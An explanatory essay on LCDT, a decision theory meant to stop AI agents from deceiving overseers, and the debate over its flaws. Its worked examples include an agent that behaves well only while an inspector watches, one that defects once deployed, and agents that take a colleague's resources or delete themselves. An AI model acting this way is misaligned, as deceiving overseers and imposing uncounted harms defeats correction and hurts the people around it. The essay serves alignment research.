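# Harm to other agents from AI systems that ignore their influence on them

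## How effects on others drop out of an agent's calculation

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It may steer a robot, place orders or send messages, and its actions can affect people, other programs and the situation it faces later. Many agents score each available action by estimating how well it would serve the goal, then take the one with the highest score. An effect on others can influence that choice only if it changes a score. If the scores leave the effect out, the agent may accept any amount of harm to others for a very small gain.

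An agent's calculation can leave out its effects on others by oversight or by design. Most of the early research treated the problem as an oversight. In 2021, however, Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger deliberately proposed such a rule in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. Under it, an agent decides as if its action could not change any other decision, including its own later ones. They wanted the agent to have no reason to deceive people, but one reader soon objected that it would also have no reason to avoid harming them. The dispute involves a few ideas from decision theory and the study of cause and effect, which can be illustrated with a robot, a visitor and a door.

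### Expected utility

Decision theorists express "take the action with the best score" as the maximisation of expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average over its possible outcomes:

EU(A) = Σ P(o; A) × U(o)

Here P(o; A) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes act A, U(o) is a number measuring how strongly the agent prefers that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The theory doesn't require these preferences to be selfish, so a utility function can also describe a person who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners.

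In a hypothetical example, a robot carries a new filter into a plant room with exposed wiring. On its way out, it can leave the door open or take one second to shut it. A visitor then comes down the corridor and either walks on or goes in. 5% of visitors go in if the door is open and 0.1% if it is shut, and one in ten of those who go in gets an electric shock. The robot's utility function subtracts 1 point for each second spent and 10,000 points for an injury. Leaving the door open therefore has an expected utility of 0.05 × 0.1 × (−10,000) = −50. Shutting it has an expected utility of −2, with one point lost for the second it takes and one for the remaining risk of injury, so the robot shuts the door.

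The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. If an injury subtracts 100 points, the utility function still ranks an injury far below a lost second, yet the robot leaves the door open, because the expected utility is −0.5 for leaving it open and −1.01 for closing it. The two options break even when an injury subtracts about 204 points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about carrying an umbrella, where two utility functions rank the outcomes identically but lead to opposite choices.

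P(o; A) has two main readings. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act, so an act can score well just because it is evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause, and LCDT is a modification of it. In Leonard Savage's version, the calculation starts from a list of "states", which are facts that affect the outcome but that the agent can't control, such as the weather. Each state has one probability, which stays the same whatever the agent does. The visitor's choice does not belong on the list, because an open door makes the visitor more likely to go in. If a modeller lists it anyway, the calculation leaves out the robot's influence on the visitor.

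### Drawing who influences what

A causal influence diagram shows such influences as arrows. Everitt, Carey and colleagues define it in *Agent Incentives* (2021) as a graph with no loops and three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for an agent's choices, and utility nodes stand for the quantities the agent maximises. Structure nodes, which other writers call chance nodes, stand for everything else the modeller includes. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. Other arrows show cause and effect, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

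To calculate with the diagram, the modeller gives each node except the decision a function that computes its value from a random term and the values of the nodes that point to it. The decision node has no function until the agent chooses a policy, which is a rule for selecting actions based on observations. The best policy has the highest expected total utility.

In the plant-room example two paths lead from the robot's decision to its utility:

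- robot's decision → time spent → utility
- robot's decision → position of the door → visitor's decision → injury → utility

Everitt and colleagues work with one decision at a time, so in their diagrams the visitor's choice would be one more structure node. LCDT treats agents' decisions differently from other nodes, so somebody, or some part of the system, has to mark which nodes are agents' decisions.

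The time the robot spends is a direct effect because it reaches an outcome without passing through any agent's decision. A bruise would also be a direct effect if the door swung into the visitor's shoulder, a risk the sums above ignore. The electric shock is an agent-mediated effect because it happens only if the visitor chooses to go in, and the robot contributes by changing that choice. Effects that pass through the same agent's later decisions also count as agent-mediated.

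This distinction adapts one from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), which describes the direct effect of one event on another as what remains when every intermediate variable is held constant. The paper also defines the effect that travels along a restricted set of paths. Here, only decisions need to be held constant. If the door is moved while the visitor's choice stays fixed, any change in the outcome is direct.

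### Side effects and externalities

The shock is also a side effect, a consequence of an agent's action that is not part of the goal its designers set, which here was to deliver a filter. Economists use a related term, externality, for a cost or benefit that an activity brings to third parties. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) applies the term to machine learning, using the example of a company that assigns time slots at the water cooler. The slots shorten queues but disrupt the informal talk that used to happen there, and collaboration suffers.

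Agents that can spend money also produce ordinary commercial externalities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchase order, placed by an agent, that changes the vendor's books, a rival's revenue and possibly the risk that workers bear, though none of them helped decide whether the agent could place orders. The usual remedies are liability after the harm and regulation before it. Liability works only if someone can trace the harm to an actor, and in this example the vendor's web page, the retrieval system that admitted it, the model that followed it and the permission to order all contributed.

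Side effects and negative externalities overlap but are not the same. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems about accidents with machine learning, Amodei, Olah and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which is what people really want. A side effect that everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented. They still expect side effects to be bad on average, because a disruption moves the world away from a state that people may have arranged to their liking.

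### Three ways to leave the visitor out

Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. They argue that an objective about one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", so an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but nobody can list everything else in the room that the robot could break.

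Indifference in the objective is one way for harm to go uncounted. The visitor can also vanish because the decision rule cuts the causal link, or because the robot never learned that the link exists. The same numbers, run four times, keep these apart:

| The robot's calculation | Leave open | Shut | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts injury, includes the door's influence on the visitor | −50 | −2 | Shut |
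| Gives injury zero weight | 0 | −1 | Leave open |
| Counts injury, cuts the link to the visitor's decision | −20 | −21 | Leave open |
| Counts injury, has never learned the link | 0 | −1 | Leave open |

A robot may correctly predict that its action will injure someone, but if it gives injury zero weight, the prediction doesn't affect its choice. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) make this kind of weight adjustable by adding the expected future reward of others, multiplied by a "caring coefficient", to the agent's own reward. When the coefficient is zero, the agent chooses as if nobody else were there. In one example, an agent in a workshop takes a tool from the shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it has finished using it, while others who need the tool have to wait.

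The robot with the cut link has a utility function that subtracts 10,000 points for an injury. But it follows LCDT, so it uses a fixed prior probability that the visitor will go in, whatever the robot does. The table sets this probability at 2%. The expected penalty for injury is then 20 points for either action, so it cancels out, and the robot leaves the door open to save one second. Multiplying the injury penalty by a thousand gives −20,000 against −20,001, and the robot still leaves the door open. It can make this choice even if it knows that its action affects the visitor. In the discussion below *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Hubinger says that the agent should be aware of the causal chains that it disregards. The cuts apply only when the agent makes a decision, and between decisions it can keep improving an accurate model of the world.

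In the last row, the only problem is that the robot doesn't know about its effect on others. Suppose it learned its job at night in an empty building. It has never seen anyone walk through an open door, so it gives that event a probability of zero. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) starts its treatment of side effects from such gaps in a system's knowledge. Forecasting systems can have the same problem. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes that a prediction about an election can trigger an underdog effect that alters turnout, and with it the result being predicted. A forecasting system that treats the electorate as fixed has no variable for this. The same paper points out that when many systems optimise in one environment, each faces surroundings that the others are changing at the same time. An agent may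 therefore learn correctly how its actions affect others and still be wrong about it a month later.

All three faulty robots leave the door open, so an observer could not tell their faults apart from behavior alone, but the faults need different remedies. Raising the weight on injury above the break-even point corrects the robot that gave injury zero weight, but not the other two. Recordings of visitors wandering into the plant room would correct the robot that never learned the link, but not the LCDT robot, which may already have that knowledge. The LCDT robot's designer has to change the decision rule, restore some of the links, or find another way to rule out leaving the door open.

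The remedies also have limits. A better utility function does not make every side effect avoidable. When a task cannot be done without some harm, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* calls for a principled way to weigh the harm against the task. More data helps only if someone collects it where the visitors are.

Amodei and colleagues distinguish failures caused by a wrong objective from failures caused by imperfect beliefs, where the objective would produce good behaviour if the system's beliefs were perfect. The zero weight is a failure of the first kind, and the unlearned link is a failure of the second. The cut link fits neither, because the designer deliberately has the agent decide using a model the designer knows is false.

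### Why cut the link on purpose

Designers have a reason to leave an agent's effects on people out of its calculation, because an accurate model of people is also useful for manipulating them. Content recommendation is the standard example. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) observes that a recommender system can perform well by making its users' preferences more predictable, even though its designers wanted it to cater to the preferences users already had. A better reward function is hard to write because someone would have to specify which preferences people ought to have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt would rather remove the system's incentive to influence preferences at all.

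Everitt and colleagues call a motive to influence something because doing so raises the agent's utility an instrumental control incentive. They prove that a causal diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive over a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to utility. A path does not guarantee the incentive, which also depends on the model's parameters. A designer can therefore remove the motive, without defining manipulation, by breaking the path in the model that the agent uses to choose. Path-specific objectives do this in training, by counting only the effects that travel along chosen paths, and LCDT does it in the decision rule.

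Deceiving an overseer depends on the same kind of path. Suppose an inspector watches the plant-room robot for a week and then decides whether it may work unsupervised. If the robot minimises time and models the inspector's decision as something it can influence, its best plan may be to shut every door that week and none afterwards. If the link from its conduct to the inspector's decision is removed from its calculation, shutting doors that week no longer has any benefit in that calculation. The robot then leaves them open in front of the inspector, who can correct it.

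Blocking only deception would be preferable if anyone knew how to do it. Shimi and Hubinger argue that nobody has a good enough definition of deception, and that a system's deceptions become impossible to detect once it reaches human or superhuman competence. They therefore exclude any plan that works by changing what another agent decides, a wider class of behaviour that includes deception.

That class also contains much harmless and useful behaviour. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* concedes that an LCDT agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it". A robot with its arms full assumes that asking the visitor to open the door won't affect whether the visitor does so. It also assumes that leaving the plant room door open won't affect whether the visitor wanders in. The cut changes only the robot's model, and in reality an open door still draws people in. The same cut that removes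 the robot's motive to deceive the visitor also removes its motive to keep the visitor away from the wiring.

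## The thought experiment: a small gain for an unlimited loss

Shimi and Hubinger published LCDT in August 2021 with a set of small decision problems, and worked out on paper what an agent following the rule would do in each. Their readers responded with diagrams and invented examples, and nobody in the discussion ran a program. The rule is short enough that anyone can check the objection to it, but this kind of argument can't show how often a working system would run into the problem.

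### How an LCDT agent decides

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* starts from ordinary causal decision theory and edits the diagram before the agent uses it. The procedure comes to four steps:

1. Take the causal diagram, with every agent's decision marked, including the agent's own later decisions.
2. Find every path that runs from the present decision to another decision, and cut the last arrow on it.
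3. Give each decision that has lost an arrow a fixed prior, a set of probabilities that do not depend on what the agent does now.
4. Compute the expected utility of each action in the edited diagram, as causal decision theory would, and take the best one.

In the plant room, the robot keeps the arrow from its own decision to the door and cuts the arrow from the door to the visitor. It therefore still correctly predicts that the door will stay open if the robot walks away. It also predicts that a visitor who goes in may get a shock, because the arrow from the visitor's decision to the injury remains.

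The robot can no longer base the probabilities of the visitor's decision on the state of the door, so LCDT calculates them using a prior over the robot's own action. Suppose that, before comparing its options, the robot assigns a 39% chance to leaving the door open. Since 5% of visitors go in if the door is open and 0.1% if it is shut, the overall chance that a visitor goes in is 0.39 × 5% + 0.61 × 0.1%, or about 2%, the figure that the LCDT robot used earlier.

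Shimi and Hubinger say it isn't clear how an agent should compute a prior over its own decisions. Koen Holtman, a commenter who had designed similar agents, asked whether the prior may take earlier events into account, such as what the agent did last time. He was content to treat this as a setting that designers could adjust. In his description of the whole procedure, the agent takes a model that is as accurate as possible and edits it to make a "planning world". It finds the best action there, then carries out that action in the real world.

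The rule has no effect where nobody has marked the agents. Shimi and Hubinger give the example of a model that represents a human as a set of mechanical parts, none of which is an agent by itself. The AI then cuts no arrows, so it keeps all its ordinary reasons both to deceive that person and to protect them. The plant-room robot therefore shuts the door if the visitor is unmarked.

### Why the cut removes a motive to deceive

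To test the rule, Shimi and Hubinger devised a problem called iterated imitation, in which an agent gains by doing badly now to change what a person does later. An agent and a series of humans play n rounds, and in each round both sides choose one of two actions. In each of the first n − 1 rounds, the agent knows what the human will do and earns 1 point for matching it and nothing otherwise. A match in the last round is worth 2n points. The last human normally picks at random, but if the agent has failed to match in every earlier round, the last human copies the agent.

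With ten rounds, an agent that matches whenever it can earns 9 points and then has an even chance of 20 more, for an average of 19. An agent that fails on purpose nine times earns nothing until the last round, when it is certain to earn 20 points. For n rounds, the average totals are 2n − 1 for matching and 2n for failing on purpose. Causal and evidential decision theory therefore both recommend failing on purpose.

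An LCDT agent cuts the causal links from its own moves to the last human's decision and assigns that decision a fixed prior. In round three, for example, a match is worth 1 point and a mismatch 0, and the agent expects the same value from the last round whichever it chooses. So it matches, and it does the same in every round before the last. In the last round, it has no preference between the two actions.

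This is a limited model of deception because no human in it comes to believe anything false. But it shares the feature of deception that LCDT acts on, which is that the agent accepts a worse result now because its behavior will change somebody's decision later. The plant-room robot that shuts doors only while the inspector is watching does the same.

Shimi and Hubinger also considered a milder cut, which removes an arrow from the diagram only after the agent's influence has passed through one decision. An agent with this cut still fails on purpose, because each of its early moves has an arrow directly to the last round. They concluded that the full cut was by far the strongest version they had.

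In iterated imitation, the agent scores 19 points with the full cut instead of 20. The loss is small because Shimi and Hubinger chose payoffs that make the two strategies nearly equal. The rule itself doesn't limit how much the agent can lose through the arrows it has cut.

### The agent that deletes itself

Joe Collman raised this thought experiment in the discussion below *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. He had first argued that the edited diagram leads to contradictory predictions. Hubinger was willing to accept the contradictions, since they arise only at the moment of decision, and asked what bad things an LCDT agent would do as a result. Collman suggested that it might delete itself to free up disk space.

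When the agent considers deleting its program, it leaves out the causal link from that act to its decision tomorrow and relies on its prior that it will work tomorrow as usual. Deletion therefore appears to free disk space today without affecting tomorrow's work, even though no program would be left to do that work.

Shimi and Hubinger had discussed a closely related case and found it reassuring. If an LCDT agent has the chance to rewrite its own decision procedure, it sees no benefit, because it assumes that the rewriting would not change any later decision. They thought it natural to suppose that such an agent would do the cheapest thing, which is nothing. That supposition works only while doing nothing really is the cheapest option. An agent that is indifferent to what becomes of its later self will let any other difference between its options settle the matter, and a few gigabytes of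 disk space is such a difference. (The example does need a diagram in which free space follows directly from deletion, and Collman later noticed that another way of drawing it would remove the gain.)

He then described the general problem as "arbitrarily bad side-effects on agents, to gain marginal utility". In a later comment, he argued that an LCDT agent will accept any loss of utility on paths that run through other agents in return for a gain of epsilon, an arbitrarily small positive amount, on paths that avoid them.

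### Deriving the trade

Collman gave no proof, but the claim follows in a few lines if the agent's utility is a sum of two parts:

U = D(a) + M(x)

Here a is the agent's action and x stands for the decisions that others make, including the agent's later self. D(a) is the utility that the action brings about directly, and M(x) is the utility that depends on those decisions. An agent with an accurate model computes

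EU(a) = D(a) + Σ P(x; a) × M(x)

where P(x; a) is the probability that the others decide on x if the agent does a, and the sum runs over everything they might decide. LCDT replaces P(x; a) with a fixed prior Q(x), which doesn't contain a:

EU(a) = D(a) + Σ Q(x) × M(x)

The second term is now the same for every action, so it cancels when the agent compares two actions a and b. The agent prefers a to b exactly when D(a) is greater than D(b), whatever the two actions really do to M.

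The direct gain is ε = D(a) − D(b), and L is the amount by which choosing a instead of b actually lowers the expected value of M. The true result of the choice is ε − L. The agent's calculation does not include L, so no value of L can change the choice.

The loss L has no upper limit if the utility function lets M take any value, however low. If M always lies between a smallest and a largest value, L can't exceed the difference between them. For example, an agent whose utility for other people's work runs from 0 to 100 can lose at most 100 points in one such choice, minus the ε it gains. That cap applies only to harm as the utility function measures it. If a programmer scores the worst possible outcome for a colleague at 0, the colleague may still suffer much more than the score reflects.

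The derivation also implies that an LCDT agent has no preference among actions if D is equal for all of them. Holtman pointed out that this happens whenever a human gives the agent its reward directly, since all the utility then depends on a human's decision. In the planning world, a random policy does as well as any other, so the agent might do something harmful without even a small gain.

None of this gives the agent a reason to hurt anyone. LCDT removes M from the comparison, and the action with the highest direct utility may help the people around the agent. Harm follows only when that action also happens to lead somebody to a bad decision, or away from a good one. Collman thought that an LCDT agent would behave unacceptably for "almost all goals in almost all environments" where it can have bad side effects on agents we care about. The algebra does not establish that the problem is this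 common. The claim is more plausible where agents compete for the same resources, because what raises one agent's direct score is often something others were about to use.

### A colleague's processors

In this invented example, an agent shares a computer cluster with a human colleague. The agent's job scores 9.0 points on the processors it already has, and 9.1 if it also takes hers. If her processors are free this afternoon, she will run a job whose result adds 50 points to the agent's utility. Otherwise, she will go home without running it.

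The true totals are 59.0 points for leaving the processors alone and 9.1 for taking them. An LCDT agent cuts the arrow from the processors to her decision and uses a fixed prior, say a probability of 0.9 that she runs her job. That would be the right average for an agent that gave itself a 10% chance of taking the processors. Her job then contributes 0.9 × 50 = 45 points to both options. The agent computes 54.0 for leaving the processors and 54.1 for taking them, so it takes them, gaining 0.1 points and losing the 50 from her job.

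Suppose the diagram has another arrow directly from the processors to the result of her job, because the job can't finish without them. This path doesn't pass through her decision, so LCDT doesn't change it. The agent still assigns a probability of 0.9 to her starting the job, but it now predicts that the job will produce nothing if the processors are gone. It computes 54.0 for leaving the processors and 9.1 for taking them, so it leaves them.

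| Calculation | Leave the processors | Take them | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True totals | 59.0 | 9.1 | Leave |
| LCDT, result depends only on her decision | 54.0 | 54.1 | Take |
| LCDT, result also depends directly on the processors | 54.0 | 9.1 | Leave |

The third calculation gives the right choice for an odd reason. The agent leaves the processors alone because it expects her to start a job that is bound to fail, when she would actually look at the queue and go home. Hubinger explained in the discussion that an LCDT agent is willing to influence things that lie beyond another agent's decision, and only assumes that it can't influence them *through* that decision.

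The new arrow also makes the fixed prior matter. In the second calculation, the prior adds the same amount to both options, so its value doesn't affect the choice. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* gives two conditions under which a prior can make a difference. The agent must have a path to some later node with no other agent along the path, and an agent that decides later must also affect that node. The result of her job meets both conditions once the direct arrow is added. If q is the prior probability that she runs the job, leaving the processors is worth 9.0 + 50q and taking them is worth 9.1, so the agent leaves them as long as q is above 0.002.

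That threshold is very low, but an agent could fall below it. Suppose the designers settle Holtman's question by basing the prior on the agent's past conduct. An agent that has always left the processors alone then has a q close to 1 and goes on leaving them alone. But if it has always taken them, she has never run her job, so q is close to 0 and leaving them now seems pointless. The agent would therefore go on taking them, even though its diagram contains the arrow meant to prevent this.

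### Which harms still count

An LCDT agent counts a harm that reaches somebody without passing through a decision, if its utility function gives weight to that harm. Examples are dropping a crate on a colleague and erasing her files. The agent counts delayed harms too, because LCDT doesn't limit how far ahead it looks. Shimi and Hubinger note that an LCDT agent might even begin a long project, such as building a paperclip factory, if its prior makes it likely that its later self will continue the work.

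The agent ignores the harms it causes by changing what somebody decides. It might discourage a colleague from starting useful work, provoke a quarrel, or leave open a door that tempts a visitor into danger. It might also make its own later choices worse. One event can cause both harms that the agent counts and harms that it ignores. If the crate knocked the colleague unconscious, the agent would count the injury, but it would still assume a 90% chance that she would run her job that afternoon.

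Counting an effect also doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid it. Collman described a person about to press one of two buttons, and an agent that swaps the wiring so that each button does what the other used to do. The swap changes the consequence of the person's decision but not the decision itself, so LCDT lets the agent count that consequence. If the swap raises the agent's utility, the agent has a motive to make it. The person then brings about something they didn't choose, much as if the agent had lied to them about the buttons. Shimi answered that he had not thought of this situation. His first reaction was to class it as open misbehaviour, because the agent would have no reason to hide the swap from anyone watching.

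### Would training reveal the fault?

Hubinger readily accepted the self-deletion example and gave the same kind of reply. He wrote that LCDT was meant to produce "an agent that's never deceptive", not one with good aims. An LCDT agent that would delete itself to save disk space will do so during training, where its developers can see the problem and correct it. They can keep adjusting the agent until it behaves well, then deploy it without worrying that it behaved well only to deceive them. He said that the agent misbehaves in deployment if and only if it misbehaves in training.

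*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* includes a decision problem that captures this argument. An agent goes through training steps with an overseer, then deployment steps without one, and can't tell whether it is in training or deployment. If it defects, it gets 1 point in training, where the overseer then stops it, or 4 points in deployment. If it cooperates, it moves on to the next step, and it gets nothing if it cooperates to the end.

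With one step of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p expects p + 4p(1 − p) points. The best value of p is 5/8, which yields about 1.56 points and gets the agent past the overseer three times in eight. (The post gives one third as the usual answer for this version, but that figure is for the standard payoffs of the absent-minded driver, the puzzle the post adapts.) An LCDT agent assumes that its actions can't affect what happens in training, so only the 4 points in deployment matter to it, and it always defects. The overseer therefore catches it every time, and it earns 1 point.

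Collman agreed that LCDT achieves this, but he doubted whether developers could first find a model that consistently does the right thing in training, since a model that decides by LCDT disregards most of its effects on people. He also thought that training such an agent might itself be dangerous, though he was less sure of that and didn't elaborate.

Hubinger's reply is strongest when the fault is easy to see. If an agent may be deceptive, a clean record in training is weak evidence, since the agent could have behaved well in order to be deployed. LCDT removes that motive, so developers can treat what they observe as a fair sample of the agent's behavior. If a program deletes itself, somebody will notice and can restore a copy. Once developers have found a bad trade, a small change reverses it. In the cluster example, a direct penalty of more than 0.1 points for taking a colleague's processors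 would be enough.

But Hubinger's "if and only if" holds only for situations that come up in training. An agent that isn't trying to mislead anyone can still act differently after deployment because its circumstances are different. For example, an agent trained on its own cluster never had the chance to take somebody else's processors. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in path-specific objectives, which are safe only if the part of the world they protect is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.

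Developers also have to notice the harm. When the colleague finds the cluster busy and goes home, no error occurs and the agent's own score goes up. Collman raised this difficulty about the rewired buttons: if developers correct the tricks they notice, training leaves them with an agent that still uses the tricks they miss. He accepted that the agent would not try to hide its tricks, but pointed out that it would have no reason to reveal them either. This is better than an agent that works to stay undetected, but it makes little difference to the person harmed whether the agent hid the harm or developers just missed it.

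Correcting the fault is harder than the small penalty suggests. Giving the harm more weight achieves nothing when the harm comes about through people's decisions, so developers have to penalise the act itself, and to do that they have to identify it. They might start with taking processors, then think of filling the shared disk, then of booking the meeting room, and so on. Shimi and Hubinger rejected this method for deception because they expected developers to remove the deceptive behaviours they could think of and be left with those too complex to imagine. Hubinger's reply on side effects comes close to relying on the same method, though in that case the agent isn't working against the developers' search for acts to penalise. Shimi conceded that he didn't know what developers should do once they had caught an agent misbehaving, and he called this a crucial detail.

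Training among real people can itself cause harm. A deleted program can be restarted, but a colleague who loses an afternoon's work loses it even if the agent is still in training. Hubinger's argument works best in a simulated environment, which must then include colleagues whose decisions respond to the agent as real people's would.

Hubinger shows that LCDT would make an agent's faults easier to observe, and Collman never disputed that. But Collman's doubt about ordinary goals remains, because Hubinger doesn't explain in his reply how repeated correction would produce an agent that treats people acceptably when its rule ignores most of what it does to them. Neither of them had evidence from a trained system. When Collman pressed the point, Hubinger proposed giving the agent the goal of imitating humans, which he thought would prevent the bad trades.

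## Repairs proposed in the debate over LCDT

Hubinger proposed that an LCDT agent should imitate humans. Its only task would be to give the answer that an idealised group of people would have given, and its utility would depend only on how close its answer was to theirs.

### An agent that only imitates

The group is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". One person receives a question and may pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who may consult further copies. If each person asks ten sub-questions and the chain extends five levels below the first person, a single answer takes the work of 111,111 people. Nobody could run this directly, so a program would have to predict the result.

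Suppose the agent imitates HCH, scoring 1 point for matching its answer and 0 otherwise. The bad trades in the thought experiment all needed a small direct gain, such as free disk space or a slightly faster job, and the agent earns no points for either. Hubinger claimed that such an agent has only one utility node it can influence without going through other agents, and that this node measures the gap between its own action and HCH's. If HCH would leave a colleague's processors alone, leaving them scores 1 and taking them scores 0. The agent also won't delete itself, because HCH wouldn't.

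If an LCDT agent imitates HCH, a colleague whose processors it could take is safe only if HCH would leave them alone, because the imitator doesn't consider how taking them would affect her. Hubinger thought HCH was probably safe to imitate, while Shimi was less sure that HCH would never deceive anyone.

LCDT is still useful when the agent's goal is to imitate HCH. The agent must contain a model of HCH, and *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* considers what happens if the agent can alter the model. An agent using ordinary causal decision theory will rewrite the model so that it always gives the same answer, which is then easy to match. An LCDT agent treats the simulated people's decisions as beyond its influence, so it gains nothing by tampering with them. Hubinger knew of no other decision theory that would make an imitator of HCH safe in this way.

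The agent could still make a bad trade. More processors might let it predict HCH more accurately, and if its utility counts that improvement, her processors are worth taking again. Hubinger, writing as evhub (2021), returned to this danger three months later in the discussion below his post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*. He proposed defining the utility over the agent's actions alone, with a boundary between the agent and the world that stays fixed whatever the agent learns. He cited a proof by Alex Turner that the general tendency to gather resources disappears when an objective covers actions and observations instead of states of the world, but added that some problems remained even then.

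Other participants doubted that the imitation would be good enough. If one simulated person in 10,000 goes wrong, about 11 of the 111,111 do, and their mistakes feed into the answers above them. Holtman worried that the recursion would amplify such errors. Collman thought it might be all right if the model of the human could estimate its own uncertainty, so that uncertainty would accumulate instead of error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about AI safety, argued in the November discussion that the imitated people would be imperfect and that using them for vast amounts of work would be fatal. Hubinger agreed that this was a fair objection to plain imitation. He also conceded that HCH was probably not capable enough for the most demanding jobs, and that training a system only to imitate HCH would most likely produce one with some other goal.

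### Agents inside the simulation

Collman's own objection concerned the simulation that the imitator has to build and keep adjusting to predict 111,111 people efficiently. Some parts of that simulation will probably make choices of their own, and if the imitator counts those parts as agents, LCDT stops it from reasoning properly about them.

For example, suppose one part of the simulation writes a summary of the question and another part, which counts as an agent, reads the summary and decides what to ask next. The imitator considers shortening the summary to save computing time. This would lead the reader to ask the wrong questions and make the final answer wrong. But LCDT removes the causal link from the summary to the reader's decision, so the imitator expects the same questions whatever the summary contains. If saving time helps its prediction at all, it will cut the summary to nothing.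 The thought experiment involved the same trade, but here the injured party is part of the agent's own simulation and the harm is a bad answer. Collman had warned that most problems "get moved to the simulation rather than solved".

An adjustment can also create contradictions. It might set some quantity to zero with 99% probability through a path that contains no agents, while the agent still assumes a 50% chance of zero through a path that contains agents.

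Hubinger said that Collman was "definitely pointing at a real concern", but he thought it was limited. He thought the difficulty arises only if the imitator actually runs agents internally, not from having the *goal* of imitating one. LCDT would push it to simulate them by other means, which might even be safer. He accepted that this might be impossible to do efficiently, in which case LCDT would have a problem. He thought the core difficulty, shared by every theory based on causal decision theory, was how an agent should split its own decision into smaller computations and know which of them to label as agents. He hoped that finite factored sets, a newer mathematical way of representing causes, would help.

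Collman doubted that "other means" existed. If a simulation gives the same output as a person for every input, any behavioural test of agency that counts the person as an agent must also count the simulation. A designer could try to avoid this by building the simulation from small parts, none of which is an agent by itself. But people can be described that way too, and an LCDT agent must not become free to manipulate them just because someone has done so.

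He also pointed out that an LCDT agent may create agents inside its simulation even though it won't aim to. Adjusting a useful component to make it more useful might sometimes turn it into an agent. The LCDT agent has no reason to want this and no good way to foresee the consequences.

### Letting the agent see its influence on some agents

Collman then suggested a partial cut, which he called LCDTn. Each agent has a rank n and, when it decides, cuts the arrows to every other agent except LCDT agents of a higher rank. A rank-1 agent could therefore predict how its adjustments would affect rank-2 and rank-3 agents, while a rank-2 agent could do so only for agents of rank 3 and above.

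In the summary example, the imitator could have rank 1 and the reader rank 2. The imitator would then take into account that an empty summary leads to bad questions, and would leave the summary intact. The reader couldn't count its influence on the imitator or on people, so the hope was that designers could allow this one kind of internal agent without bringing back the motive to deceive.

Collman expected LCDTn to fail, and said so when he proposed it. It covers only agents that already have a rank, whereas he was worried about agents that the imitator creates by accident. To reliably avoid creating them, the imitator would have to care about its influence on whether they exist, which he called "fundamentally incompatible" with complete indifference to that influence. LCDTn also doesn't protect people, since they aren't LCDT agents of any rank. The plant-room robot, for example, would still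 ignore the door's effect on the visitor.

Shimi and Hubinger had already rejected a change in the opposite direction, in which the agent cuts the arrows between other agents as well as its own arrows to them. Under that rule, the agent would model the people in HCH as learning nothing from consulting one another, so it couldn't predict HCH's answers.

### The burnt kite

Another set of repairs concerned the diagram. A commenter named Steve asked what LCDT does when an agent's action changes which actions someone else can take. Shimi replied that the agent treats the other person's action set the same way it treats their choice, by averaging over its own prior. Collman tested this answer with an example about a kite.

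Suppose a person is flying a kite, and the agent can either remark on the weather or burn the kite. The person can then move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily, but only the last is possible if the kite has burned. If the agent's prior gives a 10% chance to burning the kite, it assigns a 90% chance to the person having all three options. Under LCDT, that figure stays the same when the agent considers burning the kite. If the person picks evenly among the available options, the agent therefore expects a 0.9 × 2/3, or 60%, chance that they will be flying the kite just after it has burned.

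Collman thought ignoring one's influence on a person's options was worse than ignoring one's influence on their choice. An agent can consistently suppose that a person will disregard what it does, since that only requires the person to think oddly, but it can't consistently suppose that the person has options they don't have. He thought the agent could either believe that burning the kite does nothing or hold contradictory beliefs, such as being 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the person is still flying it.

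The first repair has the agent assume that it can't change anyone's action set. Almost any action with consequences alters somebody's later options at least slightly, so the agent would have to conclude that it can change almost nothing.

Shimi denied that the calculation contained a contradiction. The agent uses its full model of the world to draw a diagram of the task, cuts the arrows, and then decides using only the edited diagram, which lacks the facts that would expose the contradiction. Steve objected that the reasoning that lets an agent build a causal model would also show it that arrows were missing. Hubinger replied that the agent may know this and still see no benefit in abandoning LCDT, as with any other change to its own decision procedure.

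Shimi thought the real disagreement was over whether an LCDT agent needs to handle such cases at all, since imitating HCH doesn't require burning anyone's kite. That defence depends on the imitation remedy, and it doesn't help with an agent that carries filters or shares a computer cluster.

### Routing consequences through a person's options

Collman noticed that the agent's prediction about the kite depends on how the modeller draws the diagram. One modeller might write that the kite exists if and only if nobody has burnt it, and another that it exists if and only if the person could fly it. These conditions are equivalent in the example, but once LCDT has cut the arrows, the first modeller's agent predicts that the kite is gone and the second's predicts that it is probably still there.

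The same is true of self-deletion, which looked useful because it directly freed disk space. Suppose instead that deletion frees space only by changing how much memory the later self uses. If that memory use counts as part of the later self as an agent, LCDT cuts the arrow from deletion to it. The agent then expects its later self to use as much memory as ever, so deletion no longer seems to free any space.

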